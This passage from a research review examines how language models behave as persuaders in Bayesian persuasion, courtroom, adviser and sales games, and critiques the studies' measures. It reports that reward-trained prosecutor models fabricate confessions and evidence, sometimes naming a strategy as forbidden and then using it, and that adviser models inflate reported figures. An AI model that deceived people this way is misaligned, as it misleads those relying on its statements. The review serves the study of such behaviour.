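| Recommends nine in ten strong students and no weak ones | 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The lie rate is a better measure of honesty here than the truth rate, because a false recommendation helps the professor at the employer's expense. The professor who recommends everybody has a perfect truth rate, even though two thirds of his recommendations are false. The professor who never makes a false recommendation but overlooks one strong student in ten has the lowest truth rate.

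Lin and colleagues measured honesty by the absolute difference between the truth rate and the lie rate. They took the absolute value because their algorithms sometimes learned to use the two messages with their meanings swapped. The four professors score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.9, so this measure at least ranks the careless but honest professor well above the one who recommends everybody.

The truth rate rose, fell and rose again during the search. Li and colleagues thought the cause might be either the model's alignment or a strategic cycle in which each side keeps adjusting to the other. To investigate, they repeated the two-message experiments with LLAMA-3_8B_Unaligned_BETA, a model from Hugging Face. The truth rate stayed steady but did not always reach 1. They conclude that alignment causes the swings and also helps models reach full honesty.

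The second conclusion does not follow. If the professor recommends only a fraction $x$ of the strong students, the employer will tolerate a lie rate of at most $x/2$, and the professor can earn at most $2x/3$. A truth rate of 0.9 lowers this maximum from 0.67 to 0.6. A truth rate below 1 leaves both sides worse off, so it suggests that the second model played less well. To show that it was less honest, Li and colleagues would need to compare the lie rates, but they discuss only the truth rates.

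The two models also differ in more than alignment. The replacement is based on Llama 3 8B, while the main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. And if Li and colleagues ran the base model their paper links to, the supposedly aligned model had not gone through Meta's alignment training, so the difference between the two models must have some other cause.

The steady truth rate does not rule out strategic cycles either. When the employer hires nobody, the professor gains nothing by recommending strong students, so the truth rate can drift until the employer starts hiring again. A model whose letters change little from one writing style to another would show smaller swings, whether or not its training promoted honesty. A better experiment would compare one model's lie rates before and after alignment training, with a trusting employer in both cases. If the training discourages false statements, the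 aligned model should recommend fewer weak students.

### What happened without commitment or the obedience penalty

Li and colleagues also repeated the one-round games with full text after removing parts of their method. The truth rate hardly changed. The lie rate changed considerably without the obedience penalty, but only a little without commitment or without the feedback that encouraged the sender to obscure the truth.

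The small effect of commitment need not contradict the theory. The theory predicts that an employer who faces an uncommitted professor will hire nobody, but it barely restricts how often the professor lies. Testing this prediction would require the hiring rate, and Li and colleagues discuss only the truth rate and the lie rate.

They suggest that reputation replaced commitment, as it can when a sender meets a series of short-term receivers. But they ran this experiment in the one-round version, where the employer has no record of earlier letters and the professor meets no later employers. The prompt's remark about long-term benefits might make a model act as if it had a reputation, but nothing in the game rewards it for doing so.

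Lin and colleagues, cited for the reputation argument, add that receivers need some way to pass on what they have learned about a sender. Otherwise the sender can announce a respectable scheme and use an exploitative one. The one-round game does not meet this condition.

The repeated adjustments in the search can't replace a reputation either, because trust breaks down if the professor is free to respond to it by lying more.

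A more plausible explanation is that the obedience penalty had already taken the place of commitment. A large enough penalty on the employer's average losses keeps the professor from lying more often than the textbook rate, even if the employer trusts every recommendation and knows nothing about the professor's scheme.

The earlier experiments support this explanation. Lin and colleagues dropped the commitment assumption, and their algorithms still reached the professor's best outcome when they included the obedience constraint. Removing the note about commitment from the verbalised game also deprived the employer of little useful information, because the note never included the professor's lie rate. One could test the explanation by removing both the note and the penalty, since either might make up for the other's absence.

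If the penalty explains the models' lie rate, the rate reflects a limit that the experimenters built into the reward. It would not be evidence that the professor was reluctant to lie or that the employer could detect excessive lying. Without the penalty, a professor facing a trusting employer would have an incentive to recommend all the weak students.

Removing the feedback on obscuring the truth tested whether the experimenters had coached the sender into lying. The final lie rate changed little, which suggests that the coaching was not the main cause. Li and colleagues' inference that the method can learn to withhold and deceive "spontaneously" is too strong, because the sender's prompt still described it as self-interested and told it that it could conceal or mislead. The search also still rewarded styles that got more students hired. Removing the permission to mislead would show how much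 of the lying depended on the instructions.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues fixed the sender's behaviour and let only the receiver learn. The sender revealed either nothing or everything, and the receiver learned the best response in all three games. For an employer, this means hiring nobody when the sender reveals nothing and only the strong students when the sender reveals everything. Neither case requires the employer to weigh true recommendations against false ones. A harder test would fix the professor's lie rate at either 0.4 or 0.6. The employer should hire every recommended student at 0.4 and nobody at 0.6, even though the letters could look identical.

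## What happens when models are scored or trained on persuasion itself?

In the three textbook games, an experimenter can compare each message with a known fact, such as whether the student is strong. Most real persuasion concerns opinions, bodies of evidence or proposals, where there is no single fact to check the message against. Three studies extend the Bayesian persuasion framework to such cases. They let the sender argue freely, score it on how much it sways the receiver, and then train models to raise that score.

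### What a persuasion score can measure

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had one model argue for a claim and another respond with one of seven stances, from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"). The sender's payoff $\hat v$ is the number of the stance. The *persuasion gain* is the payoff at the receiver's new belief $\mu$ minus the payoff at the prior $\mu_0$:

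$$\Delta\hat v=\hat v(\mu)-\hat v(\mu_0).$$

A receiver who moves from 3 to 5 gives the sender a gain of 2. (The printed formula for $\hat v$ uses the stance that is best for the sender. That is always 7, so every gain would be zero. The reported gains make sense only if $\hat v$ uses the stance that the receiver chooses.)

Suppose the receiver reports the whole number closest to the score it expects the claim to deserve. If it knows the sender's signalling scheme, the averaging rule keeps its expected score, on average, at the starting value, so its average reported stance can rise only through rounding. Rounding can put the first stance at most half a point below the expected score and later stances at most half a point above, so the average gain cannot exceed one point. A receiver with a more abrupt rule, like the employer who either hires or refuses, could move further. A receiver who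 rounds to the nearest whole number and still gains more than a point on average must be trusting the sender too much.

The limit is stricter in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, where the sender is a prosecutor and the score is the judge's final belief in guilt minus the prior. If the judge has the right prior and knows the scheme, this score averages zero whether the prosecutor is honest, strategic or silent. On the courtroom graph, the prosecutor's payoff is a straight line instead of a step, so a string stretched over it lies flat along it. The line has no threshold to aim for, so this score cannot reward information design in the textbook sense.

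The average score can rise above zero if the judge's prior is too low. The researchers told one version of the judge that the probability of guilt was 0.1 in every case. Suppose half of the defendants were guilty. A prosecutor who always revealed the truth would leave the judge with an average belief of 0.5, for an average score of 0.4. If he instead accused every guilty defendant and one in nine innocent ones, a judge who knew this would put the probability of guilt at 0.5 after each accusation. The prosecutor would accuse about 56 per cent of defendants, so the average belief would be 0.28 and the average score 0.18. False accusations therefore lower the score unless the judge fails to allow for them.

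### How far the models moved each other

Cheng and You took claims from four collections of human arguments. Anthropic's persuasion dataset covers controversial topics, DDO comes from the website debate.org, Perspectrum contains claims and evidence from online debate sites, and CMV comes from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. They tested each sender on 475 claims, with either one message or three rounds of conversation. The receiver was always Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

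| Sender | Average gain, one round | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

A single message barely moved the receiver, whichever sender wrote it. The senders differed much more over three rounds, and DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points on a scale that spans six points. Cheng and You conclude that persuasive ability improves with model size, but Llama-3.3-70B did only slightly better than a Llama model about a ninth its size.

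Some of the three-round gain may occur because a receiver that has to state its position three times drifts towards the claim as the sender repeats it, regardless of the arguments. An experimenter could measure this drift by having the sender repeat the claim without any arguments each time, then subtract it from the other gains.

The choice of receiver mattered even more than the choice of sender. Cheng and You also tested an untrained Llama-3.2-3B as the sender. Over three rounds, it gained 0.21 points against the Llama receiver, 0.80 against Qwen2.5-7B and 1.34 against Mistral-7B. This small model gained more against Mistral than DeepSeek-R1 did against Llama. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 against Llama and 1.48 against Mistral. Persuasion gains therefore depend on both models, and two senders can be compared only if they faced the same receiver.

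Several of these averages exceed the one-point limit for a receiver that rounds its expected score. Cheng and You don't say how their receivers turned beliefs into stances, so the large gains don't prove that the receivers made mistakes. But gains this large are hard to credit to information design, since a more trusting receiver would produce them too.

Cheng and You found that receivers with medium to high prior confidence in a claim generally changed their views the most. They take this as support for the theory, which predicts that persuasion helps little when the receiver is almost certain to refuse or already agrees. This is only weak support, because in the textbook game the gain is largest just below the threshold belief, and nobody knows where the thresholds between the seven stances lie. A receiver that was more open to claims it already found plausible would show much the same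 pattern.

### Does a more varied message carry more information?

To find out whether a sender discloses information strategically, Cheng and You define a second measure, the conditional mutual information

$$I(m_t;\omega_t\mid\mathcal H_{t-1}).$$

The measure is the average amount by which the message $m_t$ reduces uncertainty about the state $\omega_t$ for someone who has already read the earlier conversation $\mathcal H_{t-1}$. The researchers interpret high values as adaptive signalling and low values as deliberate withholding.

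The letter game shows that a model that scores higher on this measure is not necessarily a better strategist. The employer starts with 0.92 bits of uncertainty about a student, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Honest letters remove all of it, letters that recommend everybody remove none, and the professor's optimal letters remove 0.25 bits.

In the debates, Cheng and You measured semantic similarity, or how close messages are in meaning, instead of calculating this quantity. Larger models wrote less similar messages as a conversation went on, and Cheng and You take this as a sign that such models adapt what they disclose. But how much messages vary doesn't determine how much information they carry. If a professor praised every student in fresh words, the letters would be very different, but the employer would learn nothing from them. A professor who only ever wrote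 "hire" or "do not hire" could reveal everything.

Cheng and You also had a language model label the persuasion strategies in the messages. Evidence, credibility and impact were the most common for both small and large models, and they infer that the models relied mainly on information. But an invented statistic would also count as an appeal to evidence, and their main results include no fact-checking. They describe their subject as truthful persuasion, but a false argument that moves the receiver two points counts as the same gain as a true one.

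### What training on the score did

Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward replies more likely. The reward was the persuasion gain against the Llama receiver, on about 2,700 examples. The average gain rose from −0.01 to 0.03 in one-round games and from 0.21 to 0.38 in three-round games. The trained model's three-round gain was still slightly below that of the untrained Llama-3.1-8B in the table, which scored 0.42.

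The improvement carried over to receivers that were not used in training. The better of two training methods raised the three-round gain from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen. Cheng and You argue that the model learned principles of information design, not just the weaknesses of one receiver. The transfer supports the view that it learned something more general, but that could be a habit of using confident phrasing or made-up facts, which might also work on all three receivers.

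*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* gives a more direct answer, because the researchers can check what the sender, a prosecutor, says in its courtroom game. The game uses 1,221 cases from the dataset used in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. That dataset covers trials at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a numbered list of evidence that the prosecutor can read and the judge cannot. The prosecutor argues for conviction over three rounds, and the judge states a probability of guilt after each one. A neutral judge starts at 0.5 and a "stubborn" one at 0.1.

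The researchers instruct the prosecutor to be honest about what it presents, but nothing enforces this. They tell the judge that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it reveals "is always true". A judge who believes this has no reason to doubt an invented confession, so a prosecutor trained only to influence the judge's belief has a strong incentive to invent one.

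The researchers trained two senders, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps with a reward based mainly on the rise in the judge's belief in guilt. The reward did not depend on the historical court's verdict. Against the stubborn judge, the average rise went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. After training, the judge ended up 96 per cent sure of guilt on average, which would be accurate only if about 96 of every 100 defendants were guilty.

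Both models also invented more evidence after training, going from about one fabricated claim per game against the stubborn judge to more than six. The average number of distinct misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25 per cent. By the end of training, 73 per cent of the smaller model's games with a neutral judge contained a fabrication, compared with nearly all games with a stubborn one. Fabrication also increased in two games that the models had not trained on, one in which a seller describes a house and one in which a nutritionist gives advice.

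In one case, two men are on trial for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A constable found the clothes under a bed in a back room. After the first round, the judge put the probability of guilt at 45 per cent, so the trained 4B model produced a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from the public house. Neither was in the file, and the video could not have existed, because no trial in the collection is later than 1913. In a forgery case, the judge was already 92 per cent sure before the last round, but the trained 8B model still added a forensic examiner, bank records and a recorded confession.

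A textbook prosecutor would have stopped once the judge was willing to convict, but these models had no reason to, because their reward kept rising with the judge's belief. A reward that depended only on the verdict would at least remove the incentive to add false evidence after that point, though not the incentive to use it to persuade the judge to convict.

### Where the courtroom study draws the line

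The researchers classify 42 persuasion strategies, 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned ones are either distortive, such as false information, misrepresentation and rumours, or coercive, such as threats, impersonating an authority and misstating the burden of proof. Leaving out evidence is not classified as misaligned. So a prosecutor who reads five accurate, damning items to the judge and withholds an alibi has used no misaligned strategy.

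This separates falsehood from selective truth, which neither Cheng and You's persuasion gain nor the lie rate in the verbalised games can do. But *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* measures only falsehood. The model that audits the transcripts already lists the items of evidence the prosecutor used. If the researchers also marked the items that favour the defendant, they could calculate how often the prosecutor withheld them, and whether training made the prosecutor more selective as well as less truthful.

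The auditor counts a claim as fabricated only if it asserts a specific new fact, such as a named person, a document or a date. Statements that something is absent do not count. If a prosecutor withheld an alibi and then claimed "there is no alibi", the auditor would not count the claim as fabricated, although it might still label it as misrepresentation. Some of the most harmful falsehoods in a game of selective disclosure are false denials like this one.

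The coercive category includes "belief coercion", which covers any statement of the probability the judge ought to reach or the decision the judge ought to take. In the textbook game, every message can be a recommended action, so the standard form of an optimal scheme would count as coercion. Yet the aligned list includes appeals to guilt or fear, time pressure and unconscious priming. The number of misaligned strategies is therefore a poor measure of honesty by itself, and the fabrication count is more informative.

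The auditor is the same model as the judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Doctoral students reviewed its labels for 30 transcripts and agreed with 95 per cent of them. The students saw the model's labels before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. The examples leave little doubt that the fabrications are real, even if the exact count is uncertain.

### Did the prosecutor know the evidence was invented?

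A model might invent a confession knowingly, which the researchers call deception, or it might lose track of what is in the file, which they call hallucination. To distinguish the two, they collected fabricated claims from each sender and asked the sender whether each claim was a true fact about the case. They asked once outside the game, with the evidence list in view, and once during the trial, when the judge interrupts with a direct question that the prosecutor must answer truthfully.

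Later in training, the models wrote fabrications that were easier to recognise but became worse at recognising fabrications. They also made more mistakes in the middle of the trial than outside it. The researchers conclude that some fabrication comes from hallucination rather than deliberate deception.

The answers given outside the game support this better than those given during it. A model that says mid-trial that its invented note is real might have lost track of the evidence or might be keeping up the lie. The researchers tell it to answer truthfully, but they had also asked it to be honest in the original game.

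A further experiment counts against ignorance as the main cause. The researchers used the in-trial question to train the models further to tell real evidence from invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at this test, yet used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. A model could therefore produce a false confession even if it could identify one when asked.

### What reduced the fabrication, and at what cost

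Telling the prosecutor which strategies were forbidden had little effect. Before persuasion training, a full list of permitted and forbidden strategies reduced the number of misaligned ones by 6 per cent in the 4B model and 14 per cent in the 8B. Adding clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini reduced the number by 45 and 16 per cent. Most of this effect disappeared once the researchers trained the models on the judge's belief, although models that had seen the GPT examples still did somewhat better. In some transcripts, the model correctly identified a strategy as forbidden in its reasoning, then used it in its argument.

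Changing the reward worked better. The researchers deducted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a game. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned strategies had fallen by 57 per cent in the 4B model and 55 per cent in the 8B model. In models that had also learned from the GPT examples, it had fallen by 72 and 61 per cent respectively.

Models trained with the penalty were less persuasive than models trained without it. When the models were trained on belief alone, the rise in the judge's belief grew by about 76 per cent in the 4B model and 132 per cent in the 8B. With the penalty, it grew by about a quarter. With both the penalty and the GPT examples, it grew by 31 per cent in the 4B model and 49 per cent in the 8B. This gap suggests that much of the original gain came from the strategies that the penalty suppressed.

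The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones, and its design may help explain why. The auditor records only whether a strategy appears in a game, so the penalty is 0.3 whether the model fabricates one claim or ten. A single invented confession that raises the judge's belief from 0.4 to 0.9 gains more than the penalty takes away. If each fabricated claim were penalized, any further inventions in that game would also lower the score.

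### Stating the odds of a lie inside the message

He and colleagues have the sender state its own lie rate as a substitute for commitment. The sender says it may be either an honest type, which recommends a proposal only if it is good, or a dishonest type, which always recommends it. The probability that it is the dishonest type is therefore its lie rate, and a receiver who believes the statement will accept as long as this probability is no higher than the optimal lie rate.

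In one of their scenarios, Alice tries to persuade her neighbour Bob, a farmer, to take up vertical farming. It has a 0.8 probability of working out well, in which case Bob gains 1, and a 0.2 probability of working out badly, in which case he loses 5. Without further information he expects to lose 0.2, so he refuses. According to the set-up, Alice would still recommend vertical farming 30 per cent of the time if it were going to work out badly. If Bob accepts this figure, her recommendation raises his belief that it will work out well to 0.93 and his expected payoff to 0.58.

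A sender who followed this rule would recommend vertical farming in 86 per cent of cases and advise against it in the rest. But He and colleagues instruct the sender to seek acceptance in every scenario, and the printed set-up does not specify whether the proposal is good. A sender who always recommends has a lie rate of 1, whatever rate it claims. Its recommendation carries no information, so Bob's belief should stay at 0.8 and he should refuse. The success rate therefore measures how often the receiver accepts a stated policy that the experiment does not require the sender to follow.

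He and colleagues tested two versions of the method, one that shows the probability calculations and one that makes the same case in everyday language. They compared these with a simple appeal and a stronger one that uses classical rhetoric. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the receiver accepted, averaged over five receiver models.

| Sender | Calculations | Everyday language | Simple appeal | Rhetorical appeal |
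|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, figures supplied | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, figures supplied | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, figures supplied | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no figures | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5, no figures | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, no figures | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The advantage over the two baselines is large when the experimenters supply the probabilities and payoffs, and much smaller when the models have to work them out from the story. The averages also include small receiver models that accept almost anything. When DeepSeek-V3.1 made the simple appeal with these figures supplied, Gemma-3-1B accepted 98 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 as the receiver accepted 15 per cent of the time.

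Training helped weak senders a great deal. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on about 1,700 successful messages by DeepSeek-V3.1 for each set-up. When the Qwen model had the figures, its success rate with calculations rose from 0.51 to 0.95. Part of the improvement may come from better arithmetic, since even the larger Qwen3-4B wrote the probability formula incorrectly in one example before training. Because the model was trained by imitation, it was not free to discover new ways of raising its score, as the prosecutors were.

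### Calculation or the look of calculation?

He and colleagues went further than the other two studies in testing why their messages worked. They removed the statement of types, which is meant to replace commitment, from the DeepSeek-V3.1 messages that included calculations. The success rate fell only from 0.98 to 0.95, still far above the simple appeal's 0.58. When they instead removed the payoffs and the updated probability, the rate fell to 0.88. Most of the advantage therefore did not depend on the receiver learning the sender's lie rate.

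He and colleagues then kept the format of the calculations but changed the content, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and receiver. With receivers that knew about Bayesian persuasion, correct calculations succeeded in 80 of 100 scenarios, incorrect ones in 56, and calculations with no bearing on the decision in 75. For receivers without that knowledge, the figures were 55, 26 and 47. Incorrect calculations clearly did worse, so the receivers were responding to more than the presence of equations. But correct calculations did only slightly better than irrelevant ones, and with 100 scenarios in each group, differences of 5 and 8 could easily be due to chance. They attribute more of the effect to the authority of numbers than to correct reasoning.

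The version in everyday language also has a weakness, because its vague phrases about the chance of a lie made the sender seem more honest than its stated policy. In a further 9,720 dialogues, He and colleagues asked receivers how often the sender would recommend a bad proposal. Receivers who had seen the calculations gave nearly the intended answer, while those who had read the everyday version underestimated this rate by about 0.09 on average.

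Higher stakes also affected the two versions differently. When He and colleagues tripled the loss from a bad outcome, the persuasion rate fell from 0.96 to 0.31 in the version with calculations, but only from 0.58 to 0.50 in the everyday version. In the vertical farming example, a loss of 15 would make accepting a bad bet even for someone who believed the stated lie rate of 0.3, so the theory predicts a sharp fall. The everyday version still persuaded receivers about half the time, which looks more like successful rhetoric than good information design.

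Twenty-five AI researchers compared pairs of messages and chose the better one on five qualities. Nobody tried to persuade human receivers, so there is no success rate for them. He and colleagues report that their methods won 63 per cent of the judgements, but this includes comparisons between their own two versions, which one of them was bound to win. Against the baselines alone, their methods won 273 of 500 judgements, or 55 per cent. They did best on logical coherence, with 69 of 100, and won 61 of 100 on persuasiveness, but lost on emotional resonance and fluency. Some judges who had not fully checked the calculations still felt that these gave a sense of authority.

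He and colleagues ran a pilot with 30 scenarios in which they varied how deeply each side reasoned about the other. The success rate was 0.97 against a receiver that did not question the sender's motives for describing its types. It fell to 0.33 when the receiver did question them, and rose to 0.57 when the sender addressed these doubts. The proposals and the sender's power to keep its word were the same throughout. A receiver that asks why a self-interested sender would admit to lying 30 per cent of the time, and not more, is treating the admission as cheap talk.

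## What do models say when nothing binds them to a disclosure rule?

Most advisers, unlike a sender that announces its own lie rate, give the receiver no figure to question. They know something the receiver does not and say whatever they like. Four research groups have put language models in this position. Their games have no announced signalling scheme and no penalty for messages that the receiver should not obey, but the models' instructions about honesty differ from study to study.

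### An adviser who wants a little more

In the letter game, the professor wants every student hired whatever the truth, so without commitment his letters carry no information. Cheap talk can carry some information if the two sides want roughly the same thing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this case in 1982, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues used it to test eight language models.

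Suppose a financial adviser knows what share of a client's savings ought to go into a fund. This share is the state, $\omega$, and the client initially thinks that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The client wants to invest exactly $\omega$. The adviser earns a commission and wants the client to invest $\omega+b$, where $b$ is the adviser's bias. If the client invests $a$, the payoffs are

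$$-(a-\omega)^2\ \text{ for the client}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -(a-\omega-b)^2\ \text{ for the adviser.}$$

An adviser with a bias of 0.12 who knows the right share is 40 per cent wants the client to invest 52 per cent.

Exact figures cannot stay credible in this game. If the client believed them, the adviser would say 52 when the truth was 40. A client who expected this would subtract 12 points, so the adviser would want to add 24.

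Vaguer claims can be credible. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.26. After "low", the client's best choice is 0.13, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.26. After "high", the best choice is 0.63. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 wants the client to choose 0.38, which is halfway between 0.13 and 0.63, so both words suit him equally well. At 0.20 he wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so he truthfully says "low". At 0.30 he wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so he truthfully says "high".

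A dividing line at 0.5 would not work. The client would choose 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high", and an adviser who saw 0.45 would want the client to choose 0.57. Because 0.57 is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, he would say "high" even though the true value was low. The lower interval has to be short enough that the adviser has no reason to do this.

In general, each interval must be $4b$ longer than the one below it. If there are $N$ intervals, the first has length

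$$\ell_1=\frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}.$$

With $b=0.12$ and two intervals, this gives a length of $(1-0.48)/2=0.26$. Three intervals would give a negative length, so the adviser can credibly use at most two. With a bias of 0.01, he can use up to seven.

This vagueness hurts both sides. With two intervals, the client loses 0.0352 on average. If the client interprets the messages correctly, the adviser's average loss is the client's loss plus $b^2$, or 0.0496. If the client learned the exact state, the client would lose nothing and the adviser would lose only 0.0144. An adviser who could commit to a disclosure rule would therefore disclose everything, unlike the professor in the letter game.

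### Exact figures with the bias added

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave each model the state, to six decimal places, and the bias, then asked for one short message. They planned the test for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four newer models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3.

None of the prompts explicitly permitted or forbade lying. The neutral prompt gave only the rules, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third included the statement that "accurate and honest communication is important".

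The models still reported precise numbers. When the bias was zero, they reported the exact state. Otherwise they usually reported the state plus the bias, so a model that saw 0.40 with a bias of 0.12 would write "0.52". At the smallest bias, 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of this sum.

The researchers scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 if a message carries no information to 1 if the receiver can identify the state. At a bias of 0.12, the models averaged 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the two-interval equilibrium. This average leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its replies. At a bias of 0.01, the models averaged 0.96.

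A model that always added exactly its bias would have scored close to 1 every time, because the receiver could subtract the bias. One likely reason for the lower score is that the scale ends at 1. A model shown 0.95 would do best if the receiver chose 1.07, but the rules don't allow that. If the model writes "1" instead, the receiver can't tell 0.95 from 0.90.

Sending "0.52" when the state is 0.40 may not be a lie. The models are prompted only for a message, so a bare number could be either a report of the state or a recommended action. The number is false if it is a report, but it accurately expresses what the sender wants if it is a recommendation. Sobel's definition of a lie requires the message to have an accepted meaning, which these numbers may not have. An experimenter could settle the question by requiring every message to begin "The true state is".

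Whether the exaggeration helps the sender depends on the receiver. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that it gains the sender nothing, because their receiver is a statistical procedure that learns to subtract the bias from many pairs of messages and states. But a receiver who took "0.52" to be the state would choose exactly what the sender wanted. A person who consults an adviser once, without knowing its bias, is closer to this second receiver.

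### Could the models have been vague?

In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium divides the scale into, but left them to find the boundaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 per cent, and the four older models almost never did.

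When the hint gave an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. No other model did this in more than 2 per cent. Some of the models that succeeded with the correct hint may therefore have been fitting intervals to whatever number they received, or recalling a well-known formula.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the newer models could play the equilibrium but did not tend to do so unprompted. As they acknowledge, this is not evidence of restraint, because a sender that cared only about its payoff would also have been precise. Their receiver corrects for any constant exaggeration, so at a bias of 0.12 the sender loses 0.0144 with a precise message and 0.0496 with the two-interval strategy. The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

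An error in parsing the messages nearly changed these results. The original program took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from numbers to states. This worked for messages such as "0.52", but the program treated "Interval 7" as the number 7. At the smallest bias, GPT-5.5 named intervals from the correct seven-part division in 80 per cent of its messages, yet the program classified it as using only two intervals. The researchers found the error by reading the messages, then added a check that compares the stated intervals with the theory without fitting anything.

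### The letter game repeated twenty times

A model that advises the same person repeatedly has a reason to be honest that a one-time adviser lacks. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) presents a large set of economic games in which this can matter. In one, a seller tries to sell a product at a fixed price in each of 20 rounds. The seller sees whether the product is good or poor and sends the buyer a message. The buyer then decides whether to buy, and learns the true quality at the end of the round.

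Suppose the price is 1, and a good product is worth $v$ to the buyer while a poor one is worth nothing. The buyer then gains $v-1$ by buying a good product and loses 1 by buying a poor one, while the seller gets 1 for any sale. With $v=2$ and a prior probability of 1/3 that the product is good, the payoffs are exactly those of the letter game, so the solutions are the same. A seller who could commit would praise every good product and half of the poor ones. In a single round without commitment, the buyer should never buy.

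Shapira and colleagues ran every combination of their chosen priors, values and rules, so 24 of their 360 versions of the game have these payoffs. The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025, making them older than most models in the other recent tests. They include GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Grok 2 and Mistral Large. The printed instructions for the seller include "You can send any message you wish" and nothing about lying or honesty.

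The main results measure what buyers bought, not how often sellers misdescribed poor products. "Efficiency" is the share of good products that buyers bought, and "fairness" is the share of poor products that they refused. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which reanalysed the same games, describes fairness as protection against deception.

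But fairness does not determine the lie rate. Suppose the seller praises a fraction $y$ of poor products, and the buyer buys a praised product with probability $h$ and never buys an unpraised one. The share of poor products that the buyer refuses is $1-hy$. A value of 0.6 could come from a seller with a lie rate of 0.4 and a buyer who believes all of the praise, or from a seller with a lie rate of 0.8 and a buyer who believes half of it. A buyer who never bought anything would produce perfect fairness, even if the seller lied about every poor product.

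Shapira and colleagues compared a single buyer, who remembered all earlier rounds, with a series of new buyers. Each new buyer saw only how often earlier buyers had bought and how often they had bought a poor product. The table gives differences in percentage points from the single-buyer version in the first row, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

| Version of the game | Good products bought, single buyer | Good products bought, new buyers | Poor products refused, single buyer | Poor products refused, new buyers |
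|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed messages, seller knows the buyer's value | 0 | −5.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Two fixed messages, seller does not know it | −3.2 | −10.9 | −13.4 | −6.6 |
| Free text, seller knows the buyer's value | −13.6 | −24.7 | −12.7 | −22.7 |
| Free text, seller does not know it | −12.2 | −22.4 | −15.6 | −22.2 |

When sellers could write free text, a returning buyer bought a larger share of the good products than new buyers did, by 10 to 11 percentage points, and refused a larger share of the poor ones, by 7 to 10 points. Greater suspicion alone doesn't explain this, because it would have led the buyer to buy fewer products of both kinds. Either sellers were more honest with someone who would remember, or this buyer was better at working out which messages to believe, but the purchases alone don't show which.

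When the seller could send only two fixed messages and did not know the buyer's value, a single buyer bought more good products but also refused fewer poor ones. This buyer seems to have been more willing to buy rather than better informed. Shapira and colleagues' general conclusion that longer relationships improve both measures does not hold in this case.

Free text also made it harder for buyers to tell good products from poor ones. They bought fewer good products than they did with two fixed messages, and in almost every comparison they also refused fewer poor ones. Shapira and colleagues suggest that free text adds noise when the product has an objective quality. It also gives a seller more ways to mislead.

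Human sellers, who played against Gemini 1.5 Flash, earned more than any of the models. This does not show that people lied more, because a seller can also earn more by building trust.

### Lies about prices

In bargaining, each side has a strong reason to hide the worst price it would accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models buy and sell ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. The seller has a *reservation price*, the lowest price it will accept, and the buyer has a maximum price it will pay. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so a deal can benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both sides submit an offer and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two.

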